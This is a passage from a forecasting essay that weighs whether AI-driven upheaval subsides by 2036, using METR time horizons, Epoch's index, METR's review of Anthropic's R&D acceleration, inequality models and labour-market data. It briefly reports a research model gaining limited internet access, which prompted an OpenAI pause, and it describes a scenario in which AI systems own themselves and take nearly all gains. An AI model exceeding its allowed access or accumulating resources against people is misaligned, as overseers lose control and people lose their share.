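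A narrow agreement that banned weapons of mass destruction and left everything else open to change might make life safer while restricting freedom only slightly. A regime that made every law permanent would preserve the bad ones too, just as locking in the laws of 1800 would have kept slavery legal.

Countries might fight over who sets the rules before any such calm. Amodei fears that AI could find nuclear submarines or disable the satellites that warn of an attack, and that the leader in AI could keep widening its lead. A country that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent would have a reason to threaten or attack its rival first. Conflict could subside once one side had won or the rivals had agreed on terms that AI could enforce, but neither is guaranteed to happen before 2036.

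### Inequality during and after the transition

Conflict within countries would depend partly on who received the income from AI. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) models when inequality would rise and then fall. In the model, production needs physical capital, such as chips and robots, and mental work, which people or AI can do. Over time, most income goes to whichever essential input is scarcest.

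People own these inputs very unequally. On the Gini index, where 0 is perfect equality and 1 means one person has everything, American incomes before redistribution score 0.42, wealth scores 0.75 and ownership of publicly traded shares scores over 0.9. Growiec and colleagues expect income from AI to be even more concentrated than income from physical capital.

If AI remains a tool, or can do only some of the essential tasks, its owners earn a lot at first. As AI becomes plentiful, its share of income shrinks and more goes to human work, which is still scarce. Inequality then returns towards its old level, though more slowly if AI has fully automated some tasks. If AI can do every essential task, wages fall towards zero as a share of income, and nearly all income goes to the owners of physical capital, which becomes the scarce input.

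Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the richest tenth of people receive 25% of all wages, 70% of the income from physical capital and 95% of the income from AI:

| Stage | Wages | Physical capital | AI | Richest tenth's share of all income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 60% | 40% | 0 | 43% |
| During the transition | 20% | 40% | 40% | 71% |
| Afterwards, if people remain essential | 60% | 40% | 0 | 43% |
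| Afterwards, if AI can do everything | 0 | 100% | 0 | 70% |

Even in the case shown in the last row, a government could reduce inequality. If it took half of capital income and divided it equally among everyone, the richest tenth's share would fall from 70% to 40%. Growiec and colleagues also consider giving each person a share of capital that they cannot sell. Both policies would work better with international agreement, because owners could otherwise move their capital abroad.

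The model gives no dates, and it assumes that ownership of each input stays as unequal as it is now. If firms adopted AI slowly, inequality could keep rising well beyond 2036 before it began to fall. Growiec and colleagues also describe an economy in which AI systems own themselves and a growing share of the world's machines. Inequality among people might then decline, but only because the AI systems would take nearly all the gains from growth.

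High inequality can last for decades without causing turbulence, but Amodei doubts that inequality caused by AI would. He thinks job losses and the concentration of wealth could lead to public anger and perhaps civil unrest while governments are also dealing with AI's other dangers.

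## Measures of AI development that would tell the views apart

Whether danger subsides will depend partly on whether AI progress slows. Researchers already measure that progress in several ways, and the views imply different results on these measures over the next ten years. Most of the differences will appear only after about 2028, and some of the measures may stop working before then.

### Time horizons

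To build its time-horizon measure, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which Nguyen and Fithian write as

*log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t*

Here *p* is the chance that the AI completes a task that takes a person time *t*. The AI's ability is *α*, and *β* measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the value of *t* at which *p* is one half.

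A model's success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, so its horizon is much shorter at higher reliability. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours at 50% success but only 70 minutes at 80%. If horizons double every four months, the 80% horizon would take about 13 months to reach 12 hours.

METR originally found that horizons doubled every seven months, which is 3.3-fold growth a year. In January 2026, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2023 at about 131 days (4.3 months). By November it was about 3.6 months, which is tenfold growth a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January update, predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) took up a large share of computing power. That slowdown had not appeared by November.

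The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied METR's assumptions about how long people take to do the tasks. Counting failed human attempts made the horizons 28% to 47% longer, but no variation changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. An error that lengthens every horizon by the same proportion doesn't affect how fast horizons grow. One untested possibility is that METR hired better people for the harder tasks. If so, they would have finished sooner, and METR would have underestimated both the length of those tasks and the growth of the horizons.

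Time horizons become hard to interpret if the trend continues. A horizon of 40 hours that doubles every four months reaches one and a half working years by the end of 2028 and almost a hundred by the end of 2030. METR's tasks are self-contained, while most human work that lasts months requires collaboration, so METR (2026) warns against guessing what such horizons would mean. Horizons at higher reliability are also hard to measure. A 99% horizon would require about 300 very different tasks of each length, and if 2% of the tasks were faulty, every model's 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

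METR's old set of tasks gave unreliable measurements above 16 hours. Its November update added much longer tasks, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still concludes that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

On the input-slowdown view, the doubling time should lengthen from about 2029. Todd estimates that two years of progress would take three to five years, which would lengthen a four-month doubling time to between six and ten months. If algorithmic progress slows too, the doubling time would be 10 to 14 months. On both the ceiling and continuing-acceleration views, the doubling time should shorten by 2028. By 2036, it should still be short if acceleration continues, whereas on the ceiling view growth should be nearly over.

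The slow-spread view is compatible with any of these paths, because it concerns work outside the laboratory. A better test is the gap between AI performance on benchmark tasks and on real ones, which is already very wide. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* tentatively put the 50% horizon for easily checked software work at between a month and several years in March 2026. Naam's figures for September imply 80% horizons of about 12 minutes for real work inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google. The different reliability thresholds explain only part of the gap. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the real tasks may have been impossible. If the gap stays this wide into the 2030s, the slow-spread view gains support.

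### Epoch's index and the choice of scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks using item-response theory, a method from school testing that estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty from all the results together. New benchmarks can therefore replace those that models have mastered.

Raw benchmark scores can hide progress. Suppose a model answers half the questions correctly, and each new model multiplies the odds of a right answer by ten. The scores will be 50%, 91%, 99% and 99.9%. The score rises by 41 percentage points, then 8, then less than 1, so progress seems to stop even though each model improves by the same factor. An index can correct for this only while some of its tests are still hard enough.

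The best models have gained about 14 points a year on Epoch's index since late 2024. Todd's slowdown would cut this to between 6 and 9 points a year around 2030, and to between 4 and 6 by 2036 if algorithmic progress also slowed. The ceiling and continuing-acceleration views both imply a faster rise by 2028, but only the ceiling view implies that the rise will have stopped by 2036.

Linear growth on this kind of index can describe the same progress as exponential growth in time horizons. When Nguyen and Fithian estimated each AI's ability on a scale without units, the scores matched the logarithm of METR's horizons almost perfectly (an *R²* of 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match), so equal yearly gains in ability correspond to horizons that multiply by the same factor each year. Nguyen and Fithian warn that this relationship may not hold for longer tasks.

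*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects more broadly that AI has no scale on which one more point always means the same improvement, as one more degree Celsius always means the same amount of warming. Researchers need such a scale to tell whether AI is improving exponentially or has hit a wall. The lack of one also weakens claims that progress has doubled in speed, because a point on an index may be easier to gain at one level than at another.

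A single number also can't fully describe what a model can do. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly level at the top of the index, but GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 percentage points lower on these tasks.

### Open problems in mathematics and science

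Researchers can also count how many open problems AI solves. The answers are unlikely to have leaked into training data, since nobody knew them. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), by the forum user djbinder, ranks open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them. By early December, 32 of the top 100 had been solved in six months, more than between 1992 and 2025. The previous record for a whole year was four. Counterexamples, which can be easier to find than proofs, made up a fifth of AI's results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

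If AI kept solving 32 problems every six months, it would finish the remaining 68 on the list by the end of 2027. The rate would then fall to zero even if AI were improving faster than ever. It might start falling sooner, since AI will probably solve the easiest problems first. A better measure would be how long new problems stay unsolved after mathematicians pose them.

All four views are consistent with AI solving most of today's list of problems by 2028. On the input-slowdown view, AI would make slower progress on new, harder problems from about 2030. On the ceiling view, AI would by then solve most new problems quickly, but the rest would stay unsolved for years.

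The slow-spread and continuing-acceleration views differ more clearly about sciences that need experiments. Bringing a new drug from discovery to approval usually takes 10 to 15 years, so even if AI shortened the early stages, few of the drugs it proposed in 2026 would reach patients before the mid-2030s. The slow-spread view would look right if confirmed discoveries in biology or materials science were still arriving at today's pace in 2036. If that pace were instead multiplying every few years, later decades could well be more disruptive.

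Mathematics may also be a poor guide to other subjects because a computer can check a proof. Newsroom America reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments in one part of METR's November update.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence on whether AI is speeding up its own development comes from METR's work inside Anthropic. A team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic also shared forecasts for a future model. But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or unreleased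 models. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models for the analysis.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate varies a good deal with the method:

| Method | Speed of progress since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
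| Anthropic's version of Epoch's index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

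The choice of models also affects the estimates. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that adding recent internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. dprkay redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) and found that a single jump with Anthropic's Mythos model, followed by a rise 1.63 times as steep as before, also fits well, which would mean that some of the acceleration happened only once.

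METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If the figure were exactly 80%, progress would have been about 1.2 times its old speed without AI's help, compared with 1.9 times with it. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, although other factors probably contributed in late 2025. It also found that AI working alone could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though researchers saw "signs of life" that this might soon change.

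Outsiders cannot check the strongest evidence. Anthropic had the sole right to redact non-public information and, in an explanation METR quotes, said the redactions removed details that could speed up other developers. METR could not describe key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, or the details of bottlenecks and forecasts. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next year. This finding matters most for choosing between the views, but the redactions cover the analysis behind it. Even the METR and Anthropic researchers who saw the evidence were unsure what to conclude, because much of it had several plausible interpretations.

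The process had other limits. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of the METR team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

Anthropic has its own threshold for this kind of acceleration. The company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI must be a plausible cause (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*).

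In August, Anthropic wrote in the public version of a document that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic considered a factor above 2 plausible, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the early-warning threshold. At the start of November, Anthropic wrote in a filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current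 models".

Cotra's rough estimate is that doubling the speed of progress takes about ten times as much research labour. If training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace, or 3.3 times as fast with Todd's growth rates. Researchers also need chips for experiments. If labour and chips matter equally, research speed rises with the square root of labour, so a speed-up of two to three times takes four to nine times the labour. Cotra's estimate is higher because ideas also get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain, but self-reports are weak confirmation.

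The next year should show whether the acceleration compounds. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation of compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year. Anthropic's index has been rising by about 29 points a year, according to dprkay's reading of the graph. If that rate increases sharply in 2027, the feedback loop is probably growing stronger. If the rate stays near 29, AI's help may be only just offsetting the growing difficulty of research. A return to about 15 points a year would suggest that much of the gain came from a single jump.

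OpenAI says in *Research acceleration* (2026) that in September it reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that can do well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Meeting that date would make an intelligence explosion before 2036 more likely, while a delay of several years would favour the views that expect slower change. Calling a system an automated AI researcher would prove little by itself, since people still set OpenAI's research priorities and judge the results. In November OpenAI published a follow-up with figures on agent use, experiments and its own version of the capabilities index, which could help outsiders judge how much of the research AI does.

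### How long each generation takes

Companies could make these trends easier to interpret by reporting generation times. A useful figure would be the time from when researchers start using a model in their work to when they start using the successor it helped them build. Release dates are a poor substitute because a company may release several versions of the same underlying model.

Suppose one generation takes six months and adds 14 points to an index, the next takes three months and adds 7, and the third takes six weeks and adds 3.5. The index rises at a steady 28 points a year. But if no generation can take less than six weeks and the gains keep halving, the index will rise at 14 points a year during the next generation and 7 during the one after that. To see this slowdown coming, someone would need to know the generation times as well as the index, because together they show that each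 generation is adding less and that there is little room left to shorten the next one.

Training a new generation of AI models can take months. Forethought argues that better algorithms could shorten both training and experiments. If each generation takes less time and brings gains as large as before, acceleration can continue. If generations take longer and the gains are no larger, that would fit the input-slowdown view, since bigger clusters take longer to build.

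Without such data, a few years of rising growth cannot show whether growth will level off. METR notes that when an S-curve is fitted only to its early part, small changes in the data lead to wildly different ceilings. A period of acceleration at the start makes the ceiling even harder to estimate. In Solomonoff's example with a three-month minimum, computing speed follows nearly the same path for the first seven years whether the ceiling is a million or a billion times the starting level.

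### Slowing down on purpose

People could also choose to slow progress. This would bring calm for a reason that none of the four views relies on, and could make the wrong view look right. If governments agreed in 2029 to limit AI, for example, the measures would flatten when the input-slowdown view predicts, even if chips and researchers were still plentiful.

OpenAI has paused some of its work twice. In August 2026 it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, in the training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited internet access. Pauses this short barely affect a yearly trend, since even at 29 points a year, 11 days amount to less than one point.

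Longer limits now have support inside the industry. Brinsa reports that in September Amodei called on AI companies to slow down. Chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research.

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing one. They suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to set the limits. A model that always gives the correct next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and a better model has a lower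 figure.

Kaplan published Anthropic's perplexity figures four days later and offered to work with OpenAI, but he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and that companies could easily game it. A limit would also push them towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at long tasks without making it better at predicting text. Perplexity might then stay flat while time horizons kept doubling, so researchers would need other measures to tell whether AI progress had slowed.

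A slowdown that developers choose should differ from one caused by exhaustion in how much progress each unit of effort brings. Suppose a company gains 20 points a year on an index. If it doubles its research effort and gains only 10 points, each unit of effort brings a quarter as much as before, which is a sign of exhaustion. If it halves its effort and gains 10 points, each unit brings as much as before, and the company could probably speed up again. Telling the two apart requires data on how much computing power goes to improving capabilities, which METR had planned to examine at Anthropic.

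Under an agreement, several companies would probably slow down on the same date or at the same level, while those outside it kept improving. If progress were exhausted instead, the slowdown would be more gradual and would affect companies whether or not they had signed. When a chosen slowdown ended, progress could surge as companies used the chips and ideas they had accumulated, so a decade of calm under an agreement would be weak evidence that the most turbulent period was over.

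### Predictions for 2028, 2030 and 2036

By 2028 these measures could show whether AI is accelerating its own development, but not whether a ceiling is near. METR needed a year of data to estimate that Anthropic's pace had changed by a factor of between 1.5 and 2.8, so a slowdown that began in 2030 might not be clear until 2031 or 2032. The table assumes that nobody slows AI down on purpose and that, on the ceiling view, AI takes over most of its own research by about 2030. If that happened later, the dates in the ceiling column would be later too.

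| Measure and latest reading | Input slowdown | Ceiling | Continuing acceleration | Slow spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Doubling time of METR's time horizon:** 3.6 months | 2028: about 4 months<br>2030: 6–10 months<br>2036: 10–14 months | 2028: under 3 months<br>2030: shorter still<br>2036: growth nearly over | 2028: under 3 months<br>2030: shorter still<br>2036: still short | Any path |
| **Epoch's index:** 14 points a year | 2028: about 14<br>2030: 6–9<br>2036: 4–6 | 2028: well above 14<br>2030: near its peak<br>2036: close to 0 | 2028: well above 14<br>2030: higher<br>2036: higher still | Any path |
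| **Open problems:** 32 of the top 100 in mathematics solved in six months | 2028: most of the list solved<br>2030: new problems last longer<br>2036: slow gains on the hardest | 2028: most of the list solved<br>2030: most new problems fall quickly<br>2036: the rest resist AI | 2028: most of the list solved<br>2030: faster results in other sciences<br>2036: faster again | 2028: most of the list solved<br>2030: little change in experimental sciences<br>2036: modest gains there |
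| **Generation time:** some months, with no regular public figures | 2028: steady<br>2030: longer<br>2036: longer, with smaller gains | 2028: shorter<br>2030: near its minimum<br>2036: short, with tiny gains | 2028: shorter<br>2030: shorter still<br>2036: short, with large gains | Any path |
| **Benchmark horizons compared with real work:** 33 to 41 times as long | 2028: wide gap<br>2030: narrowing slowly<br>2036: narrower | 2028: narrowing<br>2030: small<br>2036: small | 2028: narrowing<br>2030: small<br>2036: small | 2028: wide gap<br>2030: wide gap<br>2036: still wide |

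## Measures of the economy and public life that would tell the views apart

AI could top every benchmark while most people's jobs stayed the same, so economists need to know how AI capability changes output, wages and employment to judge how turbulent the decade is for workers. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's own institute, models these effects for the United States up to 2030.

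### From capability to output and jobs

The model treats the economy as a huge number of tasks, such as reviewing a contract. Four numbers do most of the work in each scenario:

- *m* is the share of paid work that AI can affect.
- *d* is how much of that work people actually use AI for.
- *a* is the productivity gain where they use it, as a natural logarithm.
- *ψ* is the share of this use in which AI does the task outright instead of helping a worker.

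The first three determine the gain in productivity across the economy, which is roughly

*0.6 × m × d × a*

where 0.6 is labour's share of income. In the middle scenario this is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3%. Output rises by more, 8.3%, mainly because higher profits attract investment and the country ends up with 14% more capital.

In the model, AI affects only "cognitive" occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), which employ 62% of workers. As it automates their tasks, some of these workers have to find other kinds of work, such as construction. A software engineer can't quickly become an electrician, so the model makes searching for a job outside one's own group only 17% as effective as searching within it. The extreme scenario lowers this to 4%. Pay in cognitive jobs also adjusts slowly, so employers lay people off instead of cutting wages far enough to keep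 them.

| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work tasks that involve AI (*m × d*) | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Share of that use in which AI works alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Output, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Growth in output over the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Cognitive wages, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
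| Other wages, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labour's share of income (60% before AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment among all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to these scenarios. Their modest scenario, in which they describe AI as a "normal technology", resembles the slow-spread view.

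Output hardly differs between the scenarios until after 2027, but the share of tasks that involve AI should differ sooner. That share was about 1.4% in mid-2026, and in the model it reaches 2.2%, 3.9% or 7.5% by the start of 2028, depending on the scenario.

Unemployment is a less reliable guide, because it depends on how quickly pay adjusts. If wages were fully flexible in the extreme scenario, cognitive workers' pay would be 42% lower than without AI, but only 2.6% of them would be unemployed. If wages were very rigid, their pay would be slightly higher than without AI, but 24% would be unemployed.

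The model probably understates how much AI could speed up research. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger in 2030 than it would be without AI. Research still needs physical work, and the model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation. Korinek also co-wrote the model with Davidson and Halperin in which such feedback can make growth explosive. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, more than one outside reviewer thought the new model might underestimate this effect. Other reviewers regarded the extreme scenario as a thought experiment, or thought the modest one understated what the data already show.

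Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030 largely because they leave out advances in robotics, so their results can't show whether calm follows. Growth of 15% in 2030 could be the start of a short burst or a much longer acceleration. In the model's long run, displaced workers have found new jobs and everyone earns the same wage, usually a higher one than before. But this outcome depends on AI no longer taking over new tasks, which is what the views disagree about.

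### Jobs at the end of 2026

American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. Yet unemployment fell to 4.0%, because thousands of people stopped looking for work. The labour force has shrunk by 1 million in a year, according to *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026), and 6.9 million people are unemployed, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026). If that 1 million had also been looking for work, the unemployment rate would have been about half a percentage point higher.

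Retirement and lower immigration can also shrink the labour force, so the drop does not measure AI's effect. Monthly figures are also noisy. Officials cut their estimate of September's job gain from 60,000 to 3,000. By 2030, unemployment rates in the modest and substantial scenarios differ by only 0.7 percentage points, and an ordinary recession could raise unemployment by more than that.

The Budget Lab at Yale University has tracked the mix of occupations since ChatGPT appeared. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* describes the first 33 months as broadly stable. A later reading, reported in Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds*, shows an effect on jobs as modest as that of computers and the internet. That would mean slow change, since occupational churn was at its lowest on record in the internet years. Deming and colleagues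 found faster churn up to 2024, but most of it came before generative AI.

Averages can hide trouble for particular groups. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, using ADP payroll records that cover 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. It ranks occupations by exposure, meaning how much of the work a language model could do. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment after November 2022 fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three-fifths. Employment in the more exposed group was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15% in July 2025.

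Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing those they already employed. The falls in employment are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, and employment is flat or rising where AI mainly helps workers.

### Is AI the cause?

Rising interest rates could also have cut hiring in the exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) reply in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* that interest rates affect overall employment but do not explain well why entry-level hiring fell so much more. The gap has kept widening long after rates peaked, and it remains when they exclude technology firms and computing jobs.

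But the gap shrinks when Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for education, and some of the trends began before ChatGPT. The gap is also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. The ADP sample contains too many large firms and exposed occupations to represent the whole country. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to show that AI caused the gap.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for a rise in unemployment in the summer of 2026, when many new graduates were seeking work. They used a national household survey to compare recent graduates with older graduates and with young people without degrees. They found no significant increase, even when they counted people who wanted a job but had stopped looking.

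Both results could be right. If a graduate can't find a programming job and becomes a teacher instead, employment in an exposed occupation falls but unemployment doesn't rise. The graduate may still end up with a worse career, which neither study measures.

Evidence from Europe is closer to the payroll study's findings. *AI and the Labor Market* (2026), from Germany's ifo Institute, reports that employment is falling among people starting careers in exposed occupations but is stable overall. *Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, finds that in France, hiring of young people on permanent contracts fell more in exposed occupations. Fewer contracts also ended, and firms that use AI intensively employ about as many people as other firms. Germany and France had different interest rates and pandemic policies from America's, which makes a purely American explanation less likely.

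Pay may be adjusting too. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, covered 321 American occupations and found that real wages grew more slowly in those with high AI use, with no detectable effect on employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, however, found changes in jobs but not in base pay. The Apollo result is hard to attribute to AI alone, because the slowdown was largest for the lowest earners and not significant for the highest. Low-paid workers had unusually strong wage growth after the pandemic, and the end of that boom could explain part of the result.

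The clearest sign of faster disruption would be the gap among young workers spreading to experienced ones. If the gap widened by four points a year but only among young workers, the slow-spread view would look more plausible.

### Output and productivity

American output per hour has grown by about 2.8% a year since 2023, according to the economist Jason Furman, cited in Particle.news' *AI Is Remaking Work, Not Erasing It*. At that rate, it would rise by 32% in ten years, which is healthy growth but far below the extreme scenario.

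AI probably accounts for only part of the growth in productivity. Narayanan's estimates implied a total gain of 0.1 to 0.9 percentage points, not a gain of that size per year. If AI follows a J-curve, in which measured productivity gains appear late, the official figures may still miss some of the benefit.

Growth in total output can understate a productivity gain when fewer people work. If the American labour force lost 1 million people, or about 0.6%, and hours worked fell by the same proportion, productivity growth of 2.8% would produce output growth of about 2.2%.

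Building data centres also raises output, even if nobody has yet found a profitable use for them. Vicky Redwood of the consultancy Capital Economics estimates that AI investment added 0.3 percentage points to American growth in 2025. To tell the views apart, economists should subtract this effect and look at productivity in industries that use AI. Otherwise they could mistake a building boom for the start of an acceleration, or the end of the boom for a failure of the technology.

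### What a fall in AI investment would mean

A handful of large cloud companies will spend about $800 billion in 2026, twice as much as in 2025, and perhaps $1 trillion or more in 2027. Ma (2026), in *Stocks will drop further as AI investment slows next year*, reports that Redwood expects this spending to grow more slowly in 2027 and fall by about 10% in 2028. She calculates that AI revenue from outside customers would have to grow tenfold by 2030 to justify the current plans.

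Tenfold growth in four years is 78% a year. Revenue at frontier AI companies grew at a 5.5-fold annual rate in 2026, which would increase it tenfold in about 16 months. The comparison is imperfect because cloud companies and AI developers count different sales, but Redwood's threshold is well below the recent trend. Her forecast depends on revenue growth slowing sharply, which has not happened yet.

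She expects share prices to fall first, with the S&P 500 index of large American companies ending 2027 12% below its level in early November 2026 and 17% below its October peak. She predicts slower growth in 2028 but no major downturn. A 10% cut in AI investment would take only about 0.1% off American output. Economies that make the chips would suffer more, and Taiwan's growth in 2027 would be about 3 percentage points lower.

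All of this could happen while AI kept improving. Nesov estimates that a dollar buys about 1.4 times as much computing power each year as the year before, so a budget cut by 10% would still buy about 1.26 times as much (0.9 × 1.4). Redwood expects AI running in existing data centres to add about 1% a year to American productivity for several years.

A financial crash and a technological slowdown should have different effects. After a crash alone, AI companies' shares would fall and some would go bankrupt, but the best models would keep improving and customers would use them more. In a technological slowdown, new models would bring smaller gains even at companies with plenty of money. A crash could cause a slowdown a few years later by cutting off funding for new chip factories, so researchers would need to keep tracking both company finances and model progress.

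### Long-term interest rates

In 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued that investors who expected an upheaval should already be pushing up long-term interest rates. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to die. With fewer savers, borrowers have to pay more. A standard equation for the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) shows both effects:

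*r = ρ + γg + x*

Here *ρ* is people's impatience, *g* is the expected growth of their spending, *γ* is how quickly extra spending loses its value as they get richer, and *x* is the yearly chance of extinction. If *ρ* is 1%, *γ* is 1, *g* is 2% and there is no risk of extinction, the rate is 3%. Expected growth of 10% would raise it to 11%. A 5% yearly risk of extinction, with growth still at 2%, would raise it to 8%. Low real rates would suggest that investors expect neither such fast growth nor such a high risk of extinction.

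In slides published by the Bank of England, Korinek reaches a similar conclusion by analyzing production. In an economy run by machines, the interest rate consistent with stable prices equals what the machines produce each year per unit of capital, minus wear and tear. Korinek and colleagues' scenarios for 2030 leave out the link between growth and saving. The net return on capital rises from 6.5% to only 8.3% in their extreme case, but they write that including the link could raise the return substantially.

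Interest rates may be an unreliable forecast for several reasons. People who fear losing their jobs may save more, which pushes rates down. If most gains go to a few owners of capital, the average person's spending may grow little. The few investors who expect an upheaval may lack the money to move the government bond market. Anyone who bets on higher rates also has to wait years for the profit, which is worthless if the upheaval kills them.

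Interest rates in late 2026 are hard to interpret. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports that employers faced elevated interest rates and inflation. Inflation was 3.7%, which by itself leads lenders to charge higher rates. Yields on inflation-protected bonds are a better test because they remove this effect.

Bonds of different lengths could show which decade investors expect to be faster. If ten-year inflation-protected bonds paid 4% a year and twenty-year ones paid 3%, the implied rate for the second decade would be about 2%, which would fit a burst followed by calm. If those rates were reversed, the implied rate for the second decade would be about 5%, which would fit continuing acceleration. Investors usually want extra interest for lending over longer periods, so only a large difference would mean much.

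### What economists and the public expect

In July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a four-sentence letter about AI. They wrote that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time (ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026)). The letter shows that many leading economists take the possibility of a turbulent decade seriously, but they gave no probability and made no claim about what would follow.

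Numerical forecasts are much more moderate. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* summarises a survey of economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, successful forecasters and the public. The median person in every group expected American output to grow by 2.5% in 2030, close to the modest scenario. Some economists pointed out that power plants, data centres and robot factories take many years to build, though that might only delay the fastest growth. Others saw a small chance of extreme outcomes, including war and social collapse.

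People's forecasts of growth may not match their forecasts of AI. Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 American adults what AI would be able to do by 2030, how widely people would use it and how much time it would save. When they put the answers through the model, it gave median growth of 5.3%, twice what the public had predicted directly in the other survey. Either people underestimate how much capable AI would affect the economy, or the model overestimates it. Respondents also disagreed about what AI would achieve, with 39% expecting it to make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2030 and 40% thinking it never would.

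The 2023 survey of AI researchers looked much further ahead, but a predicted date for the full automation of labour does not show which decade will bring the most change. A survey could address this directly by asking people to forecast growth, unemployment and occupational churn for both 2027–2036 and 2037–2046.

### Incidents, laws and emergency powers

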